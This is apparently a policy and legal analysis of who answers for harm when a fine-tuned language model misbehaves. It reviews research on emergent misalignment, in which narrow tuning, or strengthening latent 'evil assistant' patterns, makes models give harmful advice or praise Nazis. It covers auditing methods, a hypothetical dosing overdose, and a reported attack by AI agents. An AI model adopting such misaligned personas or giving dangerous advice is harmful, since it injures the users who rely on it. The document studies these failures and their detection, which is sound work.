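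If the bank tests 20 categories separately at the usual 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if tuning had no effect. It can avoid this by choosing one main comparison in advance and using the others only to decide what to investigate further.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping prompts on which the models are unlikely to disagree, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half. The bank would then test more borderline requests and fewer easy ones. But the failure rate on such a set would no longer estimate the rate on real customers' requests, so the bank would also need a sample of ordinary requests.

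Checking mostly requires staff time. At one minute each, grading 2,000 answers takes about 33 hours. Another model could grade them first, leaving people to check the disagreements and a sample of the rest.

The bank should run the comparison before release and save the base model's answers, because the base may not remain available. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with every model tuned from them, though it may offer some customers dedicated capacity after that. On Microsoft's Foundry, some tuned models stay available after their base is retired, so a customer could be using a tuned model with no base to compare it with.

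### Why a worse result doesn't settle the cause

The paired test can show that the model got worse after tuning, but not whether the bank's data or a latent tendency in the base model caused it. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that both can contribute.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tuned four open-weight models on medical, legal and security questions. For each subject, they trained one version on good answers and another on subtly harmful ones. The versions trained on good answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the others. Since the base models and subjects were the same, the difference came from the training answers.

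They then took the well-behaved versions and artificially strengthened individual patterns in their internal activity. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a pattern associated with requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, more than harmful training had produced in any of the models. They also tried randomly chosen patterns in three models, and these almost never had this effect. The well-behaved versions had also been tuned, but Wang and colleagues had already produced misalignment in the same way in the original GPT-4o. The harmful character was therefore available in the base model, although researchers had to activate it artificially.

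The bank can use the first part of this experiment as a control by tuning the same base model on carefully checked answers to similar questions and running the test prompts on it too. If both tuned versions were worse than the base, the mistakes in the bank's file would be a less likely explanation. If only the version tuned on the bank's file was worse, the file would be the most likely cause. The bank would still not know whether another base model would have performed better after tuning on the same file.

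This control requires another training job. The cost is modest, but a customer who discovers a problem after 6 January 2027 won't be able to start a new job with OpenAI.

### Looking for changes nobody expected

The paired test finds only failures that the bank's prompts trigger and its graders detect. A broader approach is to give both models ordinary requests and have another model describe how their answers differ.

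*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested this with 1,000 real chatbot prompts that weren't chosen to expose any particular fault. The method found that the misaligned Qwen model gave harmful advice. This advice appeared on only 3.4% of a separate set of test prompts, but whenever it appeared, the description pointed to the right model. The method also detected that the tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

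The method missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user's gender because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to those prompts, and few of the prompts called for it. The researchers therefore don't consider the method reliable enough to use alone as an audit. Their results still suggest that the bank should include prompts that might reveal such assumptions, such as questions about savings from customers who mention their age, sex or income.

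### What open weights add

With an open-weight model, the customer can also compare the models' activations, the numbers they calculate internally while processing text. If both models read the same passage, the difference at a given point is

δ = h(tuned) − h(base),

where h is the list of activations at that point. Averaging δ over many unrelated passages can reveal a change that affects the model everywhere.

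*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied this method to 33 tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each tuned model and its original, and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high", although the web text was unrelated to finance. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models.

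This method would help a bank that bought a tuned model from a software firm and didn't know how the firm had trained it. It is less useful to a bank that tuned the model itself, because it mainly reveals the subject of the training data, which the bank already knows. In the study, mixing unrelated material into the training data removed most of the trace, so the method may work less well on a varied business archive than on the narrow datasets tested.

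*Diff Mining* reports better results with mixed data, even when it contains twice as much unrelated material as tuning data. The method also found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted in one set of models. It needs only the models' scores for each possible next piece of text, but customers of closed services usually can't get those in full either.

Interpreting internal changes takes considerable skill. For each subject, Vetter and colleagues started with the 200 patterns that had increased most and the 200 that had decreased most, then selected about 30 candidates per model by hand. Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when strengthened, and those that had changed most were no more likely to do so. A bank that blamed misalignment on the largest internal change could easily be wrong.

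*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, also describes the difficulty of showing that tuning caused a feature found in the tuned model. One remedy is to retrain the analysis tool in several stages, changing the model and the data separately. More elaborate tools don't always give better results. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trained a shared dictionary of patterns for each pair of models and tested it on ten small tuned models. This method outperformed others based on sparse autoencoders but only matched simpler methods that don't use them.

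A customer with access to the weights might also be able to tell when to stop training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks how a model's activations on 115 neutral prompts change between checkpoints and uses the changes to predict misalignment. For each model, the researchers had to measure misalignment at 100 to 160 checkpoints before they could predict it. A model developer or a platform could do this once for many customers, but few customers would do it for a single model.

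### Evidence from other parties

Customers can also rely on evidence from the model developer, the platform or an outside tester. Most of this evidence concerns where a model came from or whether it has been tampered with, rather than how it behaves after tuning.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | What the developer reports about the base model | Little more than reading time for the customer | Common, but uneven in quality |
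| Declared training data | Which datasets the publisher says it used | Low for the publisher | Uncommon |
| Signed lineage record | Who signed the record, and that nobody has altered it since | Low | Signing is routine for software, less so for models |
| Provenance test | Whether a running model is probably the original or an adapted version | Many queries and some statistical skill | Research |
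| Hardware attestation | That a particular chip loaded the stated software and model | Suitable machines and specialist setup | Available commercially, but demanding to use |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a stated procedure, base model and dataset produced these weights | Usually far more computing than the training itself | Research |

A model card is a document describing a model's purpose, performance and limits. Developers of closed models publish longer system cards, which report tests the developers ran themselves. CoSAI expects model providers to document a model's origin and known weaknesses in model cards.

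*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had model cards and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that made the model less safe. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

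Even an excellent model card describes the model before the customer fine-tuned it, so its most useful part is the test method, which the customer can repeat on the tuned model.

Chae and colleagues also criticise cards for omitting a model's heritage, such as which other models wrote some of its training data. The bank would need this information to judge the risk of subliminal learning.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the team's earlier finding that publishers declare training data in a form software can read for only 7.1% of Hugging Face models. Other publishers may describe their data in the text of the model card. Such declarations are voluntary, and information can be lost as models pass from one party to another. Jewitt and colleagues traced 87,639 chains from a dataset through a model to an application in which all three had a recognised licence. In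 37.5% of them, at least one type of licence disappeared. Safety information in voluntary labels could be lost in the same way.

A customer who could see all of the base model's training data still might not be able to explain a tuned model's behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful patterns they had found, and retrieved many stories about villains and domination. Tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did, so the form of the data mattered as well as its subject.

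A signed lineage record lists the base model, training file and settings used to produce a tuned model. It identifies each file by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. OpenAI's job record contains much of this information, including the base model's version, the training file's identifier and the seed, but the customer has to trust that OpenAI's record is accurate. A signature would stop anyone from changing the record unnoticed after a dispute began, but it would not prove that the record was true when it was signed.

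Provenance tests try to identify a model from its outputs. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), Cheung, Dantam and colleagues compared statistical features of images from different models. Their test distinguished an unmodified image model from versions with adapters, with an F1 score of 0.943, where 1 would mean no missed or false detections. They tested only five adapters and assumed that nobody had used an unusual method to avoid detection. If a customer described a tuned language model as the original, a similar test could help the developer show that a harmful answer came from the tuned version, but it would not show whether the tuning caused the harm.

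Hardware attestation can provide stronger evidence of what is running. A chip measures the software loaded on a machine and signs the result with a key that the machine's operator can't read. CoSAI makes the party that serves a model responsible for checking its integrity when it loads and for running it in an isolated or confidential environment. Attestation lets the customer verify some of this without relying only on trust in the platform. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, and a harmful model can pass every integrity check.

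A cryptographic proof of training would go further by letting the bank verify that a platform had trained the agreed base model on the agreed file without altering the procedure. Some versions would also keep the file and weights secret. But the proof would not show that the resulting model is safe. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code could in principle have produced a valid proof for every step, even though the resulting model praised Nazis.

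### Inspection without diagnosis

With older cloud services, each party could examine what it was responsible for. A customer that fine-tunes a model can still examine its training file, how it uses the model, and who has access to the model. But reading the file doesn't reveal how training on it will change the model.

The tuned model's behaviour is harder to inspect, because the bank can only sample the model's answers and estimate how often it fails. Sampling is enough to find a common problem before release, and the paired test is cheap enough that a bank with a public chatbot has little excuse for skipping it. But sampling is likely to miss a rare failure or one that appears only with an unusual prompt.

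Customers have the most access when they rent machines and run open-weight models, and CoSAI makes them fully accountable for the model's behaviour in that case. But many customers lack the skills to use that access, and even specialists can't reliably trace a harmful answer to its cause. The inspection assumption therefore holds well enough to make customers responsible for testing a model for their own purpose, but not well enough to assume that a customer who tested carefully could have found every fault or known its cause.

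## Who is at fault when a fine-tuned model causes harm

If a fine-tuned model injures someone, a court must decide who pays, even when nobody can trace the fault to its cause. This is sometimes possible because negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and product liability depends mainly on whether the product was safe enough.

### A hypothetical overdose

Suppose a telehealth firm fine-tunes a model on its clinicians' messages. One company developed the base model, and another hosts it and runs the training on its platform. The tuned model passes the platform's checks, and the firm lets it answer patients' questions. A patient who has missed a tablet asks what to do. The model tells her to double her next dose, and she ends up in hospital.

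Who is at fault depends partly on why the model gave that answer. The table describes four possible causes.

| Version | What investigators find |
|---|---|
| Bad data | Some clinicians had told particular patients to double a dose. The advice was right for those patients, but the training file left out the reasons. |
| Clean data | Every message was sound, but training made the model more careless in general. Nobody had expected this. |
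| Known tendency | The base model already gave this advice occasionally. Its developer knew and told nobody. |
| Changed filter | The platform's filter used to block answers that changed a dose. The platform loosened it after the firm's tests, without telling the firm. |

None of the court cases described below decided who was at fault for harm caused by a model that a customer had fine-tuned. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from general legal rules and from disputes about other AI products.

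### What counts as carelessness

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. The injury must also be of a foreseeable kind.

The telehealth firm clearly owed her a duty, because it was treating her. She would rely on broader rules in claims against the developer and the platform. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains in its analysis of a bill on AI liability that everyone in the state is responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care or skill. In Florida, anyone who creates a general, foreseeable risk to others and can control it owes them a duty.

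In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the Florida rule to chatbots. Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself at 14 in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. The court held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released an app with foreseeable risks that they could control. The court had to assume at that stage of the case that Garcia's allegations were true.

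The platform in the hypothetical also has some control, since it can block a tuned model or filter its answers. The developer has less control because another company hosts the model. The developer's duty would probably be to test the base model and disclose any weaknesses it found.

American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case. A defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution if

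B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose clinicians spend 33 hours reading the tuned model's answers to 2,000 dosing questions, at $100 an hour. If this would make a million-dollar overdose one percentage point less likely, the firm would be spending $3,300 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. Skipping the review would be negligent. Courts rarely have figures this precise, but they make the same comparison.

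By this standard, the firm looks careless in the bad-data version. Its clinicians could have read the messages about dosing and removed advice that made sense for only one patient. The platform's screening for offensive content would not have helped much. In the known-tendency version, the developer could have sent a short notice with almost no effort, and so could the platform before it loosened the filter. The firm might still share the fault in those two versions if it never tested the model on dosing.

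The case is hardest for the patient if the data was clean. If the firm tested dosing properly and found no problems, and the platform ran the checks it had promised, perhaps nobody was careless. She would then have no negligence claim, however serious her injury.

In California, none of the three companies could avoid liability by arguing that the model caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars that defense for defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of other people's fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026).

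The word "modified" plainly covers the telehealth firm, and perhaps also the platform that ran the training. But the law doesn't make those who modify a model more responsible than those who develop it. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites that case as evidence that whoever deploys an automated agent is responsible for its conduct.

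### Rerunning the conversation

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. With a language model, investigators can send the patient's exact message to the base model and the tuned model thousands of times and compare the responses, whereas they can't repeat a car crash without the faulty brake.

Suppose the base model recommends a double dose in 0.2% of runs and the tuned model does so in 1%. If tuning never prevented a bad answer that the base would have given, the probability that tuning caused this one is

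(0.010 − 0.002) / 0.010 = 0.8, or 80%.

Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. By this calculation, a claimant can meet that standard by showing that fine-tuning more than doubled the rate of bad answers. American courts have used similar reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals, although a person's exposure can't be repeated the way a model test can.

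The experiment requires saved copies of both models, and the same system prompt and settings for each. It measures the effect of tuning as a whole, which includes the platform's default settings and the random seed as well as the firm's examples. If the two rates are equal in the known-tendency version, the firm's modification made no difference, though the firm could still be at fault for releasing a model it hadn't tested.

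The changed filter produces a different problem. The answer reached the patient only because the model wrote it and the filter let it through. Without either event, she would not have been hurt. Emergent misalignment can have the same structure, since the damage may require both a particular training file and a susceptible base model. Let D be 1 if the firm uses that file and 0 if it uses a safer one, and let B be 1 if the base model is susceptible and 0 if it isn't. The harm is then

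H = D × B.

Changing either value to 0 prevents the harm, so each company's contribution is a but-for cause of the whole injury. Neither company can avoid fault by pointing out that its contribution would have been harmless alone.

This formula doesn't give either company a natural share of the blame, because the training file's contribution depends on whether we add it before or after the susceptible model. If we add the file first, it contributes nothing, and if we add it last, it contributes everything. Averaging the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, gives each company half, even if one behaved recklessly and the other took every precaution.

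American juries usually compare the parties' fault instead. They might assign 70% of it to a firm that never tested dosing and 30% to a developer that published vague documentation. Jurors are judging conduct, so they don't need to separate the developer's effects on the weights from the customer's. The failure of traceability is therefore a smaller problem for negligence law than for the shared responsibility model. However, states differ on whether the patient can collect all her damages from one company if the other can't pay.

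### Who could have foreseen it

Researchers have published many experiments in which narrow training damaged a model's broader behaviour. Blycha and colleagues, citing cases from several countries, explain that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. This would weaken a defendant's argument that nobody could have predicted the particular failure. In one Australian case they cite, a risk counts as foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful.

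Under that approach, the telehealth firm could foresee the overdose without having heard of emergent misalignment, because language models make mistakes and a medical mistake can injure a patient. The research matters more when the harm is remote from the model's task. Suppose the firm tuned a model only to write appointment reminders, and the model then encouraged a patient to stop taking insulin. Common sense would have given the firm little reason to expect this, so it would become important to ask what the firm should have known about the research.

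The developer and the platform can less easily plead ignorance. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on bad health advice and described how it became broadly misaligned. Platforms that test models after tuning evidently expect some customers' training to make models less safe. A warning from either company could also make the risk foreseeable to the customer, which would then have less excuse for not testing.

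Harm can be foreseeable but still unlikely, though. In OpenAI's experiments, training on ordinary human mistakes caused very little misalignment. For the clean-data version, these results support a small value for P, the probability of harm in the negligence formula. A firm may therefore be excused from an expensive search for hidden personas, but not from spending a few hours testing the model with dosing questions.

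California makes a broader foreseeability argument in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. It also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

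The suit concerns OpenAI's own testing, not customers' fine-tuning. If California wins, the patient's lawyers could still use the state's argument that a company that knows its models are unpredictable should expect them to cause harm. They would have more trouble using it against the telehealth firm, which doesn't know the base model as well as a developer would.

### Products, parts and modifications in American law

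Product liability can help a patient who can't prove carelessness, but only if a product injured her. Character Technologies argued that its app, Character.AI, was a service. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it. The lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms were design choices, while the characters' statements about suicide were content.

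The patient would face the same distinction between content and design. An instruction to double a dose is content, but letting a system send such instructions without a clinician's approval is a questionable design choice. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some courts instead consider whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

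An approval step would be a good alternative for the patient to propose because it could have prevented the overdose in all four versions, and she would not need to explain what had happened inside the model's weights. This claim would be mainly against the telehealth firm, which designed the service. To make a claim against the developer, she would need to identify a safer base model or a warning the developer should have given.

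The known-tendency version suits a claim for failure to warn. In *Garcia*, the court explained that the missing warning must be a sufficiently direct cause of the injury, called a proximate cause, and that a plaintiff who already knew the risk can't meet this requirement. The developer would normally warn the firm, not the patient, so the patient would have to show that a warning would have changed what the firm did, for example by leading it to block all dosing advice. If the developer had described the problem clearly and the firm had ignored it, much of the fault would shift to the firm.

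A base model also resembles a component of a larger product, such as the engine in a car. Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a sound component can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

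Garcia used this rule against Google, alleging that its employees had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI. The court held that Google would not be a component supplier just because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without processors from Google's cloud business. The court allowed the claim to proceed on those allegations.

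The court contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not by itself amount to substantial participation. A platform that runs a customer's tuning job seems closer to Google's alleged role, because its software computes the weights of the finished model. A developer that tunes its own closed model for a customer is even more exposed to liability, since it supplies the component and helps integrate it.

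A developer of open weights, such as Meta, supplies a component, not just similar technology. But it takes no part in a customer's later training, so the patient would probably have to prove that the base model was defective from the start. In the clean-data version, it is hard to say whether being easily misaligned is itself a defect. The developer could argue that customers want a model they can change, and the patient could reply that some base models withstand careless training much better than others.

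Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine services sold to everyone don't count as substantial help. The court allowed this claim too, because she alleged that Google had learned of the dangers from internal reports and had adapted its services for Character Technologies. A platform that sold the telehealth firm a standard tuning service, without knowing of any defect, would have a good defence.

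*Garcia* ended without a final ruling on these points. In January 2026 the parties agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Duffy reported for CNN that Google and Character.AI's founders were parties to the agreement and that its terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The ruling on Google shows only that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

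Finally, the developer could argue that the firm had changed its product too much. Florida follows section 402A of the older *Restatement (Second)*, which applies strict liability to a product that reaches its user "without substantial change". Fine-tuning can alter every entry in a weight matrix, which supports this defence. But courts are generally less willing to excuse a manufacturer that could foresee the modification, and a company that sells fine-tuning expects customers to change the model.

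The defence works best in the bad-data version, where the modification introduced the fault. It would also suit a case where the customer deliberately trained away the model's refusals. It should fail in the known-tendency version, because the fault existed before the customer changed anything.

### Europe's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, even without proof that they were careless. It explicitly covers software, whether installed by the customer or used through the cloud. Following a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

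Each member state must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the patient would sue under that law. If her country missed the deadline, she generally could not enforce the directive directly against a private company.

According to the EU directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a substantially modified product counts as new when someone puts it back on the market or into service. If the telehealth firm tunes a 2025 base model in January 2027, the new rules could therefore apply to the tuned model even though the base is older.

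The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer who lost savings after following reckless advice from a bank's chatbot would need another legal basis. It also excludes information itself. A defendant might argue that the instruction to double a dose was only information, but the patient could reply that she was suing over the software that produced the dangerous advice. This resembles the argument over design and content in *Garcia*.

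#### Who counts as the manufacturer

The developer is the manufacturer of the base model. Whether the telehealth firm becomes the manufacturer of the tuned model depends partly on who controlled the modification. Anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. But a modification is within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer performs, authorises or consents to it.

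A developer that tunes its own closed model for a customer has surely consented to the change, so it can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after it first released the base model. The telehealth firm may still be a manufacturer too, because the definition also includes anyone who puts their name on a product or develops one for their own use. The definition therefore covers a firm that tunes a model only for itself, a case that CoSAI's roles and the Cloud Security Alliance's definitions leave unclear.

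Open weights are harder to classify. Under the recitals, merely making it technically possible to integrate software isn't consent, but a licence that expressly permits modification seems to go further. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Even if that exemption protected the developer, a firm that built the software into its own commercial product could still be liable for the software's defects.

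Only some fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no other test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also increase the risk, create a new hazard or change the nature of an existing one. Turning a general chatbot into a source of dosing advice could meet this test. The more thoroughly a developer anticipates such uses in its risk assessment, the harder it may be to call the customer's change substantial.

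A base model can also be a component of the telehealth firm's service. If the model is defective and makes the service defective, the patient can claim against the manufacturers of both. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

#### Proof and defences

The patient would normally have to prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as training records and test results. The court must presume a defect if defendants fail to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Defendants can try to rebut the presumption.

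If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the patient even after disclosure, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that whatever it presumes is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity and make clear that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works internally. This addresses the problem of tracing a harmful answer better than the negligence rules do, but she would still need evidence that her account is likely. She could start with tests of both models on her original message.

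Defendants can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Published research on emergent misalignment therefore makes it difficult for a developer or a telehealth firm to argue that it could not have known about the general effect.

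Even if some tuned models are known to become careless, it may not have been possible to discover that this one had. A defendant could argue that the failure was too rare for testing to reveal, or appeared only after an unusual prompt. But the directive's test is whether the defect "could be discovered", however expensive that would have been. The relevant period can also continue while a hosted model remains under the manufacturer's control, so new research may weaken the defence. Member states can keep existing laws that deny this defence, or introduce new exceptions to it for particular products, so the result may differ between countries.

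The table applies the main defences to the four versions of the overdose.

| Version | Likely defence | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The developer says the defect in the service came from the firm's design or instructions | This protects a component maker, not a company that counts as manufacturer of the whole product |
| Clean data | A defendant says nobody could have discovered the defect | Researchers had described the effect, and suitable tests might have found it |
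| Known tendency | The firm says the defect was in a part its modification did not affect | Tuning changes the model as a whole, though identical results from both models would help the firm |
| Changed filter | The firm blames the platform | The firm can also be liable for a component it chose to integrate |

In the clean-data version, the recitals support the patient's claim. Under them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. That description fits software that learns after release more clearly than a model that a customer deliberately retrains, but a court could apply the same reasoning to both.

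When several companies are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from any one of them. That company can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. Defendants can't reduce what they owe her by blaming someone else, and contract terms can't limit her rights.

The directive leaves claims based on carelessness to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

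### Rival ways to allocate responsibility

These laws combine several ideas about who should pay. One is that fault should lie with whoever has control, as in the shared responsibility model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the duty to assess an AI system should lie with whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. They draw on Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), who would allocate accountability by actual control, regardless of contract terms.

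This works well for the changed filter, which only the platform controlled, but less well for the tuned weights, which all three companies helped to produce. Cobbe and her co-authors recognise this difficulty. They argue that each company in an AI supply chain sees little beyond its immediate partners, so neither the producer nor the deployer has both the knowledge and the control it needs.

Making whoever modified the model responsible would be simpler, because a training job leaves a clear record of who started it. It would also give customers a strong reason to test their models before release. But a developer that knew about a fault and concealed it would escape responsibility. The rule could also discourage useful changes, because a firm that added safe examples to make a model more cautious would become responsible for all of the model's behaviour, while a firm that left the model alone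 would not.

A principle from the economic analysis of law would place the cost of a harm on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In the bad-data version, that is the telehealth firm, which could have read its own messages. In the other versions, it is the developer, which could have disclosed the known tendency, or the platform, which could have announced the change to its filter. These answers match most people's sense of who was at fault, and the principle encourages each company to take the precautions it is best placed to take.

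Fault is again hard to assign in the case where the training data was clean. Automated audits of tuning jobs are cheap but often miss unintended damage. Requiring a clinician to approve every dose change would work better but cost the firm much more. A court would have to estimate the cost and effectiveness of each precaution, probably years later and with better tools than the companies had at the time. It might also find that two companies both had to take precautions to prevent the harm.

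Under joint liability, the injured person does not have to solve this problem. The patient collects her compensation, and the companies argue about their shares afterwards. The main disadvantage is that the richest defendant may pay for everyone else's mistakes. If the telehealth firm went bankrupt, a developer with a small share of the fault could have to pay the whole amount. It might respond by raising prices or refusing to let medical firms tune its models.

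That drawback seems acceptable when a patient has suffered a serious injury, because the companies can investigate the model, buy insurance and negotiate with one another, while she can do none of these things. Among the companies, which one could have prevented the harm most cheaply is a better guide to responsibility than which one modified the model, because under that test the developer would be responsible for a fault it concealed and the firm for messages it never read. The test gives no clear answer in the clean-data version, where no company could have taken an obvious precaution that would have worked, and the division of responsibility may depend on what the companies agreed in advance.

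## When regulation treats the customer as the provider of the model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties before anything goes wrong, whereas product liability law decides who pays after someone has been hurt. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under their own name. A customer that fine-tunes another company's model can also become a provider.

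The Act can treat a customer as the provider in two ways, because it has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o or Llama, can perform a wide range of tasks. A system, such as the bank's chatbot, is the finished software that uses a model. Whether the customer counts as the provider of a general-purpose model depends on how much they changed it. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, it depends mostly on what the customer uses the fine-tuned model for.

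### The one-third test

According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give other documentation to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning makes a customer a provider, so the Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. A downstream modifier, the EU term for a party that changes someone else's general-purpose model, becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original model did.

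The usual estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Of the six operations per weight and token, about two go into running the model and four into working out how to adjust it.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the bank tunes it on 10 million tokens, enough for 20,000 complaint summaries of 500 tokens each:

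Original: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

The threshold, a third of the compute used to train the original model, is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 500,000 times what the bank used. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a modern AI processor, would finish the bank's job in about three hours but take 166 years to reach the threshold.

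If the customer updates all the weights, N is the same on both sides and cancels out. The test then depends only on whether the customer trained on more than a third as many tokens as the developer, which here means more than 5 trillion. Training an adapter takes about a third less computation than full fine-tuning, because the software doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights.

| Training of the 70-billion-weight model | Tokens | Operations | How far below the threshold |
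|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | |
| Threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | |
| Bank's data, full fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 times |
| Bank's data, adapter | 10 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 750,000 times |
| 6,000 short code examples, full fine-tuning | 2 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 million times |

Reinforcement training uses more computing power because the model also has to write its own answers. If it wrote 160 million tokens, at about eight operations per weight per token, the total would be 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold is still about 23,000 times higher.

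If the bank can't find out or estimate how much computing power the developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², if it isn't. The lower figure would apply to the bank, since the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵. That would lower the bank's threshold by a factor of 63, but its tuning job would still be about 8,000 times too small to reach it.

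### What the test measures

The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It expects fine-tuning to make a customer a provider only in exceptional cases.

The last row of the table represents roughly as much training data as the insecure-code dataset that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, assuming a little over 300 tokens per example. The test measures how much training the customer did, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. This may be because, as OpenAI's research suggests, narrow training brings out a character that the base model had already learned, which should take far less computing power than teaching the model something new.

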